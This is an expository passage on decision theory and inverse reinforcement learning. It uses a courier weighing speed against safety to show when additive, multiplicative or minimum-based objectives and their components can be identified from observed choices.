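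The first condition is independence. If the courier prefers speed 4 to speed 2 at one level of safety, he must prefer it at every level, and his preferences between levels of safety must likewise be the same at every speed. A courier with an additive objective satisfies this because, when he compares two speeds at the same level of safety, the safety term is the same for both and cancels.

The second condition is double cancellation. In the courier's case it requires that

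if (2,4) is at least as good as (4,2), and (1,2) is at least as good as (2,1), then (1,4) is at least as good as (4,1).

To see why an additive courier must satisfy it, write the two premises as inequalities:

f(2) + g(4) ≥ f(4) + g(2)
f(1) + g(2) ≥ f(2) + g(1)

Adding them and cancelling f(2) and g(2), which appear on both sides, leaves f(1) + g(4) ≥ f(4) + g(1).

Loftus applies the condition to two tables that differ in one cell. They are shown here as percentages, relabelled for the courier. A higher number means a better trip, and only the order of the numbers matters.

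| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 4 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Safety 2 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Safety 1 | 10 | 35 | 40 in the first table, 55 in the second |

Both tables satisfy independence, since the numbers rise along every row and up every column. Both also satisfy the premises of double cancellation, because 70 is more than 65 and 45 is more than 35. The conclusion holds in the first table, where (1,4) scores 50 and (4,1) scores 40. It fails in the second, where (4,1) scores 55, so no rescaling can turn the second ranking into a sum.

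The first ranking has an additive form. If the three levels of speed are worth 0, 2 and 3, and the three levels of safety are worth 0, 4 and 6, the nine totals come out in the right order, including the tie between (2,2) and (1,4). But values of 0, 3 and 4 for speed and 0, 5 and 8 for safety work equally well. In the first solution, going from speed 1 to speed 2 is worth twice as much as going from speed 2 to speed 4, and in the second it is worth three times as much. The ranking of these nine trips therefore shows that the courier could be adding, but it doesn't determine the values he adds.

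Finer choices remove most of this freedom. Luce and Tukey's theorem assumes that some change in speed can offset any change in safety, and the reverse, and that no difference in value is infinitely large compared with another. If the ranking also satisfies independence and double cancellation, then suitable functions f and g exist, and any other pair that works has the form

αf + β and αg + β′, with the same positive α in both.

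The observer can choose a zero for each component and one common unit, and the choices determine everything else.

We use the improvement in safety from 1 to 2 as the unit. Starting from speed 1, we find the speed at which a trip with safety 1 ties with (1,2). We then find the speed at which a trip with safety 1 ties with a trip at that speed and safety 2, and so on. Each step up in speed is worth one unit. For the multiplying courier, the speeds are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each doubling of speed adds the same value, and f is a logarithm. For a courier who adds raw levels, the speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

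A fixed set of trips requires more checks. Loftus notes that a table with M rows and N columns contains one test of double cancellation for each choice of three rows and three columns, which makes 100 tests for a five-by-five table. When choices are noisy, a few tests may fail by accident. Even a table that passes them all may not have an additive representation. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) report that a general characterisation for finite sets requires an infinite series of cancellation conditions, of which double cancellation is one of the simplest. For any particular table, however, a computer can determine whether an additive representation exists by checking whether a finite set of linear inequalities has a solution.

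### Why the minimum fails

A courier who cares only about the worse of the two goals fails the first test. He is indifferent between (4,1) and (1,1), since both have a minimum of 1. If his objective were additive, then

f(4) + g(1) = f(1) + g(1), so f(4) = f(1),

and he would have to be indifferent between (4,4) and (1,4) as well. In fact he prefers (4,4), which has a minimum of 4, to (1,4), which has a minimum of 1. A change of scale cannot help, because any scale that preserves his ranking also preserves his ties.

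Everything depends on the tie being exact. Loftus classed interactions of this sort, in which a factor has no effect at all at one level of the other, with those that survive any change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues prefer to call them "borderline nonremovable", because an ordinary significance test cannot establish that an effect is exactly zero. The caution matters for the courier. Suppose his objective is really

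(speed⁻¹⁰⁰ + safety⁻¹⁰⁰)^(−1/100).

This function is within 1% of the minimum on every trip, but it ranks trips in the same order as −speed⁻¹⁰⁰ − safety⁻¹⁰⁰, which is a sum. The true minimum gives (4,1) and (1,1) the same value of 1, whereas this function gives (4,1) a value of 1 and (1,1) a value of about 0.993. Under logit choice with σ = 1, this courier would pick (4,1) over (1,1) about 50.2% of the time, and an observer would need more than 300,000 choices between the two for the departure from 50% to reach twice its standard error. In practice, an observer who uses only the direction of preferences cannot distinguish the minimum from a sum of very steeply curved components.

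Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The courier who counts goals at level 2 or higher passes, because the count is a sum once each component's levels are rescaled to 0, 1 and 1. The courier who gives strict priority to safety also passes, at least on these nine trips, because ranking them by the sum of ten times safety plus speed gives the same order.

### What chance adds

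Choices between gambles show more about an agent's utilities than choices between sure outcomes do. Abbas explains that any increasing transformation of a value function ranks sure outcomes in the same order, but an agent who maximises expected utility needs a more definite scale. On that scale, a trip's utility is the probability p at which the courier is indifferent between taking the trip for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best trip with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so differences in utility can be compared.

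Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, uses gambles to define additivity. In the simplest case, the courier chooses between two coin tosses. One leads to (4,4) or (1,1), and the other to (4,1) or (1,4). Speed is equally likely to be 4 or 1 in both tosses, and so is safety. The tosses differ only in whether the good levels come together. A courier whose utility is additive doesn't care about that, while other couriers may:

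| Courier's utility | Toss between (4,4) and (1,1) | Toss between (4,1) and (1,4) | Preferred toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | neither |
| Sum of base-2 logarithms | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Product | 8.5 | 4 | first |
| Minimum | 2.5 | 1 | first |
| Square root of the sum | 2.12 | 2.24 | second |

The test works in both directions. If the courier is indifferent for every pair of levels x and y compared with fixed levels x₀ and y₀, then

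u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y),

and moving u(x₀, y₀) to the other side writes u as a function of x plus a function of y.

The couriers in the second and third rows rank all sure trips identically but differ in how they rank the tosses. The multiplying courier strictly prefers the first toss, so any rescaling of his utility that made the tosses equal would misrepresent his attitude to gambles. But an observer can still describe his utility as 2 raised to the sum of the logarithms. Under that description, his goals do not interact and he likes risk in the total. The courier in the last row adds speed and safety but has a curved utility of the total. Fishburn's test rejects additive utility for him too, and the test alone cannot distinguish an interaction between goals from an attitude to risk.

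The test also assumes that the courier maximises expected utility. If he instead applies the minimum to expected levels, as in the last of the three versions of the minimum rule that Mertens and colleagues distinguish, his objective will look additive. Both tosses have an expected speed of 2.5 and an expected safety of 2.5, so he is indifferent between them. Any other rule applied to expected levels would produce the same false result. His choices can still show that he does not maximise expected utility, because he strictly prefers the toss between (4,1) and (1,4) to either trip for certain.

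### Measuring the interaction

*Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1971) showed that a single number describes the whole interaction if the courier's preferences among gambles on speed are the same at every fixed level of safety, and his preferences among gambles on safety are the same at every fixed speed. Keeney calls this condition, which is weaker than Fishburn's, mutual utility independence.

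Set the utility of a reference trip (x₀, y₀) to zero. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The condition on speed therefore gives the first equation below, and the condition on safety gives the second:

u(x, y) = f₁(y)·u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)
u(x, y) = f₂(x)·u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

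[f₁(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [f₂(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

The left side depends only on safety and the right side only on speed, so both must equal a constant, k. Substituting it back gives Keeney's formula:

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y)

When k is zero, the utility is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, because 1 + k·u(x, y) equals the product of 1 + k·u(x, y₀) and 1 + k·u(x₀, y). One trip with both components away from their reference levels is enough to find k:

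k = [u(x₁, y₁) − u(x₁, y₀) − u(x₀, y₁)] / [u(x₁, y₀)·u(x₀, y₁)]

With (1,1) as the reference trip, the multiplying courier's utilities for (4,1), (1,4) and (4,4) are 3, 3 and 15, so k = (15 − 3 − 3)/9 = 1. The adding courier's utilities are 3, 3 and 6, so k = 0.

An interviewer can find these utilities with a few questions. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, describe an outcome with one component at its best and the rest at their worst, and ask what chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would be equally good. The multiplying courier would answer 20% for speed and 20% for safety, and the adding courier 50% for each. If the answers sum to 1, the utility is additive. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive and the goals reinforce each other. If they sum to more than 1,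 k is negative and each goal partly substitutes for the other. Changing the unit of utility changes the size of k but not its sign. If the best trip is worth 1 instead of 15, the multiplying courier's k is 15.

For three or more components, *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives a set of sufficient conditions, with no more conditions than components. Each condition concerns either trade-offs between two components or gambles on one, so a person can reasonably judge whether it holds.

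In 1972, the planning committee of Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm, scored its objectives with a weighted sum. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how Keeney later questioned Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the group's companies, about ten attributes such as retained earnings and staff training. Nair's constants summed to 4.505, which put k close to its lower limit of −1. The committee explained this by saying that with high retained earnings the firm could take care of the other attributes later. The answers also depended on the period, since a firm can make up for one bad year more easily than for three. Having one attribute at its best and the others at their worst was as good as a 75% chance of the best outcome when the levels lasted one year, but only a 67% chance when they were averages over three years.

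Keeney's formula doesn't fit every interaction. For example, the minimum courier might have to choose between speed 2 for certain and an even chance of speed 1 or 4. When safety is 4, the gamble is worth 2.5 to him and the sure speed is worth 2, so he gambles. When safety is 2, speed above 2 is useless to him, so the gamble is worth only 1.5 and he takes the sure speed. His attitude to gambles on speed depends on safety, which violates utility independence. An interviewer who ignored this and used the corner trips would find that (4,1) and (1,4) both have zero utility, and the formula for k would divide by zero. The Choquet integral can represent his rule because it assigns weights to groups of goals as well as single goals.

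### Noise as a scale

An observer who never sees the courier gamble may still get a scale from his inconsistency. Under logit choice, the log-odds between trips reveal differences in value, so the observer can estimate the interaction contrast

v(4,4) − v(4,1) − v(1,4) + v(1,1),

which is the gain from speed when safety is high, minus the gain from speed when safety is low. These four trips form the smallest factorial experiment. With σ = 4, the three main couriers would choose as follows:

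| Combination rule | Interaction contrast | Chooses (4,4) over (4,1) | Chooses (1,4) over (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| Product | 9 | 95% | 68% |
| Minimum | 3 | 68% | 50% |

The observer converts each rate into log-odds and subtracts. For the product, this gives 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, which is 9 divided by σ. If σ is unknown, the observer can still identify the sign of the contrast and its size relative to another difference in value.

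The conversion to log-odds matters because choice rates summarise binary outcomes on a bounded scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a recent discussion of interactions in psychology, identifies both features as making removable interactions a particular hazard. Suppose the adding courier, with σ = 1, chooses between each trip and a fixed alternative as good as (1,1). Raising speed from 1 to 4 lifts his acceptance rate from 50% to 95.3% when safety is low, and from 95.3% to 99.8% when safety is high. On the percentage scale, speed seems to matter about ten times as much when safety is low, but in log-odds it adds 3 in both cases.

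Using the noise in this way requires assuming that it acts on differences in the objective itself, though it might act on something else, such as ratios. The sign of the contrast does not depend on the exact shape of the logit curve. Under any rule where the chance of choosing one trip over another rises with the difference in their values, the observer could find the sign by comparing the two rates in each row of the table.

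Suppose a courier multiplies each trip's speed by its safety and chooses between two trips with probabilities proportional to these products. He picks (4,4) over (4,1) with odds of 16 to 4, and (1,4) over (1,1) with odds of 4 to 1, which is 80% of the time in both cases. A second courier adds the natural logarithms of speed and safety and follows logit choice with σ = 1. His choice rates match the first courier's for every pair of sure trips. An observer who assumes logit choice will calculate a contrast of zero for both couriers and conclude that neither has interacting goals.

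Fishburn's coin tosses can distinguish these two couriers, provided each applies his own choice rule to expected utilities. The first courier values the toss between (4,4) and (1,1) at 8.5 and the other toss at 4, so he picks the former 68% of the time. The second values the tosses equally, so he picks each 50% of the time.

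## Can components be recovered when nothing is known about them beforehand?

An observer may not know what a demonstrator cares about, or may be unable to measure it. The observer then has to infer the components from the same choices used to infer everything else. Even if the observer knows the overall reward exactly, and knows whether the demonstrator adds or multiplies the components, almost any components will fit that reward.

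Take any reward r, and let g be any function of the state and action. If the rule is a sum, g and r − g are possible components. If the rule is a product and g is positive, g and r/g will do. For the minimum, the observer can raise either component as far as he likes wherever the other equals r. Here are some ways to split the values of three routes:

| Route | Overall value | Sum | Another sum | Product | Minimum |
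|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 | 5 + 1 | −10 + 16 | 3 × 2 | lower of 6 and 9 |
| Main road | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0 + 4 | 1 × 4 | lower of 7 and 4 |
| Lane | 2 | 0 + 2 | 10 + (−8) | 2 × 1 | lower of 2 and 2 |

The first component is higher for the bridge in one sum and for the lane in the other. Splitting a reward leaves one free number for every action in every state, compared with one per state for potential shaping.

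### Does knowing the rule rule anything out?

A theory might be testable even if we cannot identify the components. A fixed sum gives each trip one value, whatever else is on offer, so a courier who picks a trip from a list must still pick it when some of the other trips disappear. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. With three trips there are four lists of two or more, and 24 ways to choose one trip from each list. Only six of the 24 satisfy IIA, one for each strict ranking of the trips. A violation of IIA would refute a sum, a product and a minimum of unknown components, but no pattern of choices would refute just one of these rules, because each can produce all six.

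In some theories of inner conflict, the value of an option can depend on which other options are available. Suppose a courier scores each trip on speed and safety, according to where it falls between the worst on offer (0) and the best (1), then adds five times the speed score to four times the safety score. Given a choice between a trip with speed 4 and safety 1, written (4,1), and another with (2,2), he picks (4,1) by 5 to 4. Now add (1,1), which he would never choose. Because 2 is no longer the worst speed on offer, the total for (2,2) rises to about 5.7 while (4,1) stays at 5, so he switches to (2,2).

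Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study a class of rules that can depend on the list in this way. Each component is a "self" with its own utility function. The researcher knows exactly how the selves' utilities combine, but not the utilities themselves. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that such a theory typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves.

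They count violations of IIA. A given number of selves can reproduce any pattern of choices with up to a certain number of violations, and that limit grows in proportion to the number of selves. A finite set of options allows only finitely many violations, so with enough selves the theory fits every possible pattern. The working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that under an extra condition on scale, five selves per violation are generally enough, so about 15 selves would account for a courier who violates IIA three times.

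Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, studied a simpler theory, in which an agent makes each choice using a single ranking but can use different rankings for different choices. With N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any set of choices. For example, suppose there are nine trips, and let b be one that the courier does not pick when all nine are on the list. Each of the other eight trips gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the courier picks one of those eight from some list, the ranking with that trip on top explains the choice. If he picks b, at least one other trip must be missing from the list, and the ranking with that missing trip on top explains the choice, because b is the best of what remains.

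Kalai and colleagues prove that, for choices among N options, the share of patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero as N grows. If a small number of rankings explains an agent's choices, that is therefore some evidence of structure. They give the example of a diner who picks chicken over steak but switches to steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

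Still, the number of rankings may be a poor guide to the number of goals. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale, perhaps by balancing two opposed goals. With 100 candidates, more than 40 rankings are needed to explain this voter under their theory. The count can also be too low. Someone might do what is morally best if it meets a certain moral standard, and otherwise act selfishly. A single ranking reproduces all of that person's choices, even though they have two goals.

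### Letting people answer "incomparable"

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who compares two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, meaning the expert cannot rank them. Most systems that learn from comparisons discard the last answer as a mistake. Drago and colleagues treat it as a sign that the expert's goals conflict, and cite experiments in which people postponed decisions more often when the options involved more conflict.

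In their model, each trajectory has a utility on each of d components. Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the first trajectory's advantages over the second. Only their total and their spread matter:

T = δ₁ + … + δ_d
D = √[(δ₁ − T/d)² + … + (δ_d − T/d)²]

Each answer has a score:

- First better: T/2
- Second better: −T/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γD + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The constants α and β measure how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ measures sensitivity to conflict. With one component and only the first two answers, the model is logit choice with σ = 1. For a courier whose components are the raw levels of speed and safety, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, it gives:

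| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) with (1,1) | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| (4,1) with (2,2) | 21% | 8% | 35% | 37% |
| (4,1) with (1,4) | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

The model assumes that clear preferences follow the sum of the components. An observer who uses it tries to recover the components but assumes the rule for combining them.

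Fitting the model is harder than fitting ordinary logit choice. The usual method minimises the negative log probability of the observed answers. Drago and colleagues prove that this quantity is not convex, or bowl-shaped, in the utility differences for any sensible model of the four answers, so a downhill search may get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. They call a model sensible if the most likely answer is a clear preference when one trajectory is hugely better on every component, "equally good" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when there are huge differences in opposite directions.

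The proof supposes that the negative logarithm of each probability is convex, and examines the answers along the line δ = (x, −x) as x goes from very negative to very positive.

1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its negative logarithm levels off. A convex function that levels off at both ends must be flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore some constant p along the whole line.
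2. In the middle, "equally good" is likelier than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.
3. "Equally good" is likelier than p in the middle and less likely than p at the ends. Convexity allows such a fall only if the probability goes all the way to zero.
4. At each end, the two clear preferences therefore share the remaining 1 − p. Each is less likely than p, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the reasoning in step 1, both probabilities are constant.
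5. The probability of "equally good" is what remains, so it is constant too. It is zero at the ends, so it must be zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

In practice, a search may stop at a fit that isn't the best. Drago and colleagues give an efficient way to find the best fit for two components whenever one exists, but they leave the problem open for three.

### Two components or three

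Drago and colleagues prove that the answers to the comparisons determine α, β and the sum of the components if the fit is perfect, the data are unlimited, the comparisons are varied enough, and each component is an unknown weighted sum of known features of the trajectories.

The agent's answers do not determine how strongly the components conflict, because halving every component's deviation from the average and doubling γ leaves γD unchanged. For example, advantages of (3, −3) with γ = 0.5 produce the same answers as advantages of (1.5, −1.5) with γ = 1. The observer therefore has to assume a scale for the conflict.

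Once the scale is fixed, whether the components can be recovered depends on how many there are. If there are two, the observer can recover both but can't tell which is which. If there are three or more and they ever conflict, infinitely many sets of components fit the behaviour equally well.

Suppose the courier also cares about comfort. In one comparison, the first trip's advantages in speed, safety and comfort are (3, 0, 0). In another, they are (−1, 2, 2). Both sets total 3 and average 1, and their squared deviations from the average are 4, 1 and 1, so both have a spread of √6. With the same constants as before, the model gives both comparisons the same probabilities: 41% for the first trip, 2% for the second, 25% for "equally good" and 31% for "incomparable". Yet the first comparison involves no trade-off, because the first trip is faster and otherwise just as good, while in the second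 the courier must give up speed to gain safety and comfort.

To be a real rival, a different set of components must match the answers to every comparison. One such set replaces each component with twice the average of all three, minus that component. This turns (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2), and it preserves the total and the spread of any other list of advantages. The rival's first component is then

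(−speed + 2 × safety + 2 × comfort) / 3,

so the observer cannot tell whether the courier has a goal of going fast or a goal that speed counts against. With two components, the same recipe merely swaps them, because twice the average of speed and safety, minus speed, is safety.

The reason for the difference is geometric. With two components, the deviations from the average lie on a line, and only flipping the line changes them without changing their size. With three, they lie in a plane, which can be rotated by any angle without changing their size.

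Part of this ambiguity arises because the model measures conflict by how much the advantages differ in size, even if they all favour the same trajectory. An expert who said "incomparable" exactly when some goals favoured one trip and others favoured the other would treat the two comparisons above differently, and the rival components would not reproduce that expert's answers. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their measure. With four or more components, no value of γ meets two requirements at once: that "incomparable" is the most likely answer in every extreme conflict, and that it is less likely than a clear preference whenever one trajectory is at least as good on every component and better on one. They conjecture that four possible answers can identify only a limited number of components, but have not proved this for other models.

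### Knowing what affects only one component

Knowing the number of components helps. Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information on the number of selves, and Drago and colleagues assume that the observer knows it. Inferring the number from the answers is hard even without noise. Finding the smallest number of components that explains a finite set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even knowing the right number of components may not be enough to recover them, as the three-component example shows.

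Economists have found another source of information in households, whose members play the role of components. An outsider sees what a household buys, but not how its members decide. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) assumes only that the result is efficient, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. If the members' utilities are concave, such a household acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of them, with weights that can change with prices, income and other circumstances. In general, infinitely many combinations of utilities and weights would lead to the same purchases. But if each member has no use for at least one good, the purchases almost always reveal everything that matters for the members' welfare.

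The algebra in Chiappori and Ekeland's supplement shows how this works. In a simplified version, Ann and Ben spend their budget on clothes for each of them and on their children. Each would divide the money in fixed proportions if left to decide alone, and the household's proportions are a weighted average of the two. Ann has no interest in Ben's clothes, nor Ben in Ann's. The government changes which of them receives child benefit, which affects their influence but not their tastes:

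| Share of spending | Ben receives the benefit | Ann receives the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's clothes | 20% | 30% |
| Ben's clothes | 15% | 10% |
| Children | 65% | 60% |

Let w be Ann's weight when Ben receives the benefit. Spending on Ann's clothes rises by half, so her weight must rise to 1.5w. Spending on Ben's clothes falls by a third, so his weight must fall from 1 − w to two-thirds of that. The new weights must add up to 1:

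1.5w + (2/3)(1 − w) = 1, so w = 0.4.

Ann alone would therefore spend 20/0.4 = 50% on her clothes and the rest on the children. Ben alone would spend 15/0.6 = 25% on his clothes and 75% on the children.

Both conditions are necessary. If the outsider doesn't know who cares about which clothes, one member might want to spend 35% on Ann's clothes, 7.5% on Ben's and 57.5% on the children, and the other 15%, 17.5% and 67.5%. The household's spending would then match the table exactly if the first member's weight rose from 25% to 75%. If the outsider knows who cares about which clothes but never sees the benefit change hands, any value of w from 0.2 to 0.85 fits.

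Some variables seem to shift influence without changing tastes. In an earlier version of their work, *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (2005), Chiappori and Ekeland cite a study that used divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market as such variables. Where these favoured women, women worked less and men worked more.

For the courier, the observer might assume that street lighting matters only for safety and late fees only for speed, and then watch how the courier's behaviour changes when a recent accident shifts the emphasis towards safety. The assumption about lighting is the weak point, because if the courier also enjoys well-lit streets, the observer will draw the wrong conclusion about both goals.

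The household approach does not require an additive rule. Anyone who maximises a product of components, or any other rule that increases with each component, chooses efficiently. The non-additivity appears as weights that change with the circumstances. But the argument assumes smooth preferences and a budget that people can divide as finely as they like, so it does not apply directly to a choice among nine separate trips.

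### Could any components explain the data?

An observer can also ask whether any set of components could explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) use a test of this kind from economics in a setting where a radar operator tracks a group of drones and wants to know whether they coordinate, meaning that their joint behaviour is Pareto optimal. An option is Pareto optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

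At each time t, the drones face a constraint that works like a budget with prices p_t, and the operator sees each drone's action x_t. The data pass the test if, for every drone, there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t)

for every pair of times s and t. Here u_t is the drone's utility at time t, and λ_t is the extra utility it would get from a slightly looser constraint. A computer can check whether such numbers exist by linear programming, and any solution gives a possible utility function for each drone.

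A single observation always satisfies the condition, because the only pair of times is that time with itself, which gives 0 ≤ 0. Any single action is therefore the best choice for some goal.

Two observations can be enough to violate the inequalities. Suppose a drone chooses (2,0) at prices (2,1), spending 4 when (0,2) would have cost 2. At prices (1,2) it chooses (0,2), again spending 4 when (2,0) would have cost 2. The inequalities then require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other.

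Passing the test is weak evidence of coordination, because the inequalities treat each drone separately. Drones that ignored one another and each pursued their own goal within a fixed budget would also pass.

The components of a single demonstrator's objective are more like household members whose individual consumption is hidden. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) gives tests for this case that use only prices and total purchases. These tests are harder to fail, because if the two choices above were a household's purchases, one member might have decided the first and the other the second. When the weights can change freely, m members can explain any m observations in this way.

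### Do good decisions require the components?

Perhaps none of this matters if the aim is to act well on someone's behalf. An assistant that could find the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal options, might offer it to the courier and let him choose. If his options are (4,1), (2,2), (1,4) and (1,1), the first three are on the front and (1,1) is not.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, distinguish recovering hidden rewards from choosing policies with low regret. They define regret as the cumulative performance gap between the best policy on the Pareto front and the chosen one. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to approximate the front grows in proportion to the number of components and to the inverse square of the permitted error.

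Their estimation method takes as input the difference between two trajectories on each component, so the observer must already be able to measure every component, and only the weights are unknown. Their theorems do not show that an observer can succeed without this ability. Their definition of regret also needs weights, because without them there is no single best policy on the front. They leave non-linear rules for combining the components to future work.

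Drago and colleagues give guarantees without assuming that anyone can measure the components. The policy that maximises the sum of the components is the same for every set of components that fits the answers. With two components, a policy that is best under some weighting of the learned components is also best under some weighting of the true ones. With three, a policy is certain to be Pareto optimal if it is best under a weighting of the learned components that is close enough to equal, as about 60% of all possible weightings are. If it is best under any other weighting, no alternative can beat it on all three components at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any component. They describe the guarantees for more than three components as vacuous.

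These guarantees are strongest for the sum, which ordinary comparisons would have revealed anyway, and they help least when someone wants to adjust a single goal. If the learned components are the rival set described earlier, an assistant asked to maximise the first one would score an improvement of 3 in speed, with nothing else changed, as a loss of 1. It would therefore turn down a faster trip that was just as safe and comfortable.

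Even an assistant that has the right components can miss what the agent wants if the agent combines them non-additively. Suppose the courier cares about the lower of speed and safety on each trip, and can choose among trips that score (4,1), (2,2) and (1,4) on the two. He wants (2,2). If speed has weight w and safety 1 − w, then (2,2) is worth 2, (4,1) is worth 1 + 3w and (1,4) is worth 4 − 3w. One of the last two is always worth at least 2.5, so no weighting makes (2,2) the best. Drago and colleagues point out that weighted sums find the whole Pareto front when it is convex, as it is when policies can randomise and only average returns count. But (2,2) is then no longer on the front, because tossing a coin between the other two trips gives an average of 2.5 for both speed and safety. The courier would still prefer (2,2), since whichever trip the coin picks has a minimum of 1, so an assistant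 that offered him the entire front would leave out the trip he wants.

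## What does standard inverse reinforcement learning infer when objectives combine non-linearly?

Standard methods search for an ordinary reward, which may be a weighted sum of known features or a free-form table with one number for each action in each state. They usually find one even when the demonstrator has no such reward, and it can fit the observed choices perfectly.

### What an ordinary reward can reproduce

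Suppose a courier ranks policies by applying some rule to their expected returns in speed and safety. An ordinary reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the component rewards can too, by the theorem of Skalse and Abate mentioned earlier. So a free-form table can't reproduce any ranking of this kind that a weighted sum can't.

The proof represents each policy by a list x of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Every expected return is then linear in x. The expected return is r · x for a reward r, and r₁ · x and r₂ · x for the two components.

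1. Suppose r reproduces the courier's ranking. If two policies have the same expected speed and the same expected safety, the courier is indifferent between them, so r · x must be the same for both.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes in those probabilities can move x a little way in any direction the environment allows.
3. Let d be a direction in which neither component's return changes, so that r₁ · d = r₂ · d = 0. By step 1, r · d = 0 as well.
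4. A linear function that never changes unless r₁ · x or r₂ · x changes must be a combination of them. So r · x = w₁(r₁ · x) + w₂(r₂ · x), up to a constant.

The weights can be zero or negative, and the argument works for any number of components.

John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. If a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member expects the same utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, components replace members and trajectories replace outcomes. Their theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, which assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible lottery over them. An environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of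 the lotteries over them.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules and find that an ordinary reward can reproduce them only in degenerate cases:

| Rule applied to expected returns | When an ordinary reward can reproduce the ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | All goals that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Minimum | The same goal has the lowest return under every policy |
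| Number of goals that reach their thresholds | No goal has policies on both sides of its threshold |
| One goal, once another reaches a threshold | Both goals rank policies alike, or no policy reaches the threshold, or every policy does |

Outside these cases, even a very large weight on safety cannot reproduce strict priority for safety, because randomised policies can gain speed for an arbitrarily small loss of safety.

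### Three routes

A real demonstrator reveals only some choices, not a ranking of all policies, and may apply the rule that combines the objectives to each trajectory's returns instead of to expected returns. Suppose a courier can make one delivery by a fast route with returns (10,0) in speed and safety, a middle route with (4,4), or a careful route with (0,10). If he maximises the expected minimum of each trajectory's returns, he takes the middle route, because its minimum is 4 and the other two have a minimum of 0.

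As with the courier's trips earlier, no non-negative weights that sum to one can make the middle route optimal. If speed has weight w, the fast and careful routes are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the middle route is worth 4. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give a similar example of a taxi that has time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. One ride in each never has the highest weighted average, whatever the weights.

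To see what a standard method would infer, suppose the courier follows logit choice with σ = 1. He takes the middle route 96% of the time and each of the others about 2% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes a weighted sum can fit these choices in different ways:

- If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, and σ is 1, the best fit is a weight of ½ on each goal. It predicts the middle route only 16% of the time. Estimating σ as well would raise this only to 33%, by treating the choices as pure noise.
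- If the weights can have any sign, the best fit is −2 on each goal. The routes are then worth −20, −16 and −20, which reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. The observer concludes that the courier dislikes both speed and safety.

A free-form reward of 0, 4 and 0 for the three routes also fits exactly. An observer who arrived at either exact fit would find no sign of a problem in the data.

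The errors appear when the routes change. Suppose roadworks reduce the middle route to (1,1), and a new route opens with (3,3):

| Route | Returns | Courier's own value | Weights of ½ | Weights of −2 | Free-form reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10,0) | 0 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| Middle | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 |
| Careful | (0,10) | 0 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| New | (3,3) | 3 | 3 | −12 | unknown |

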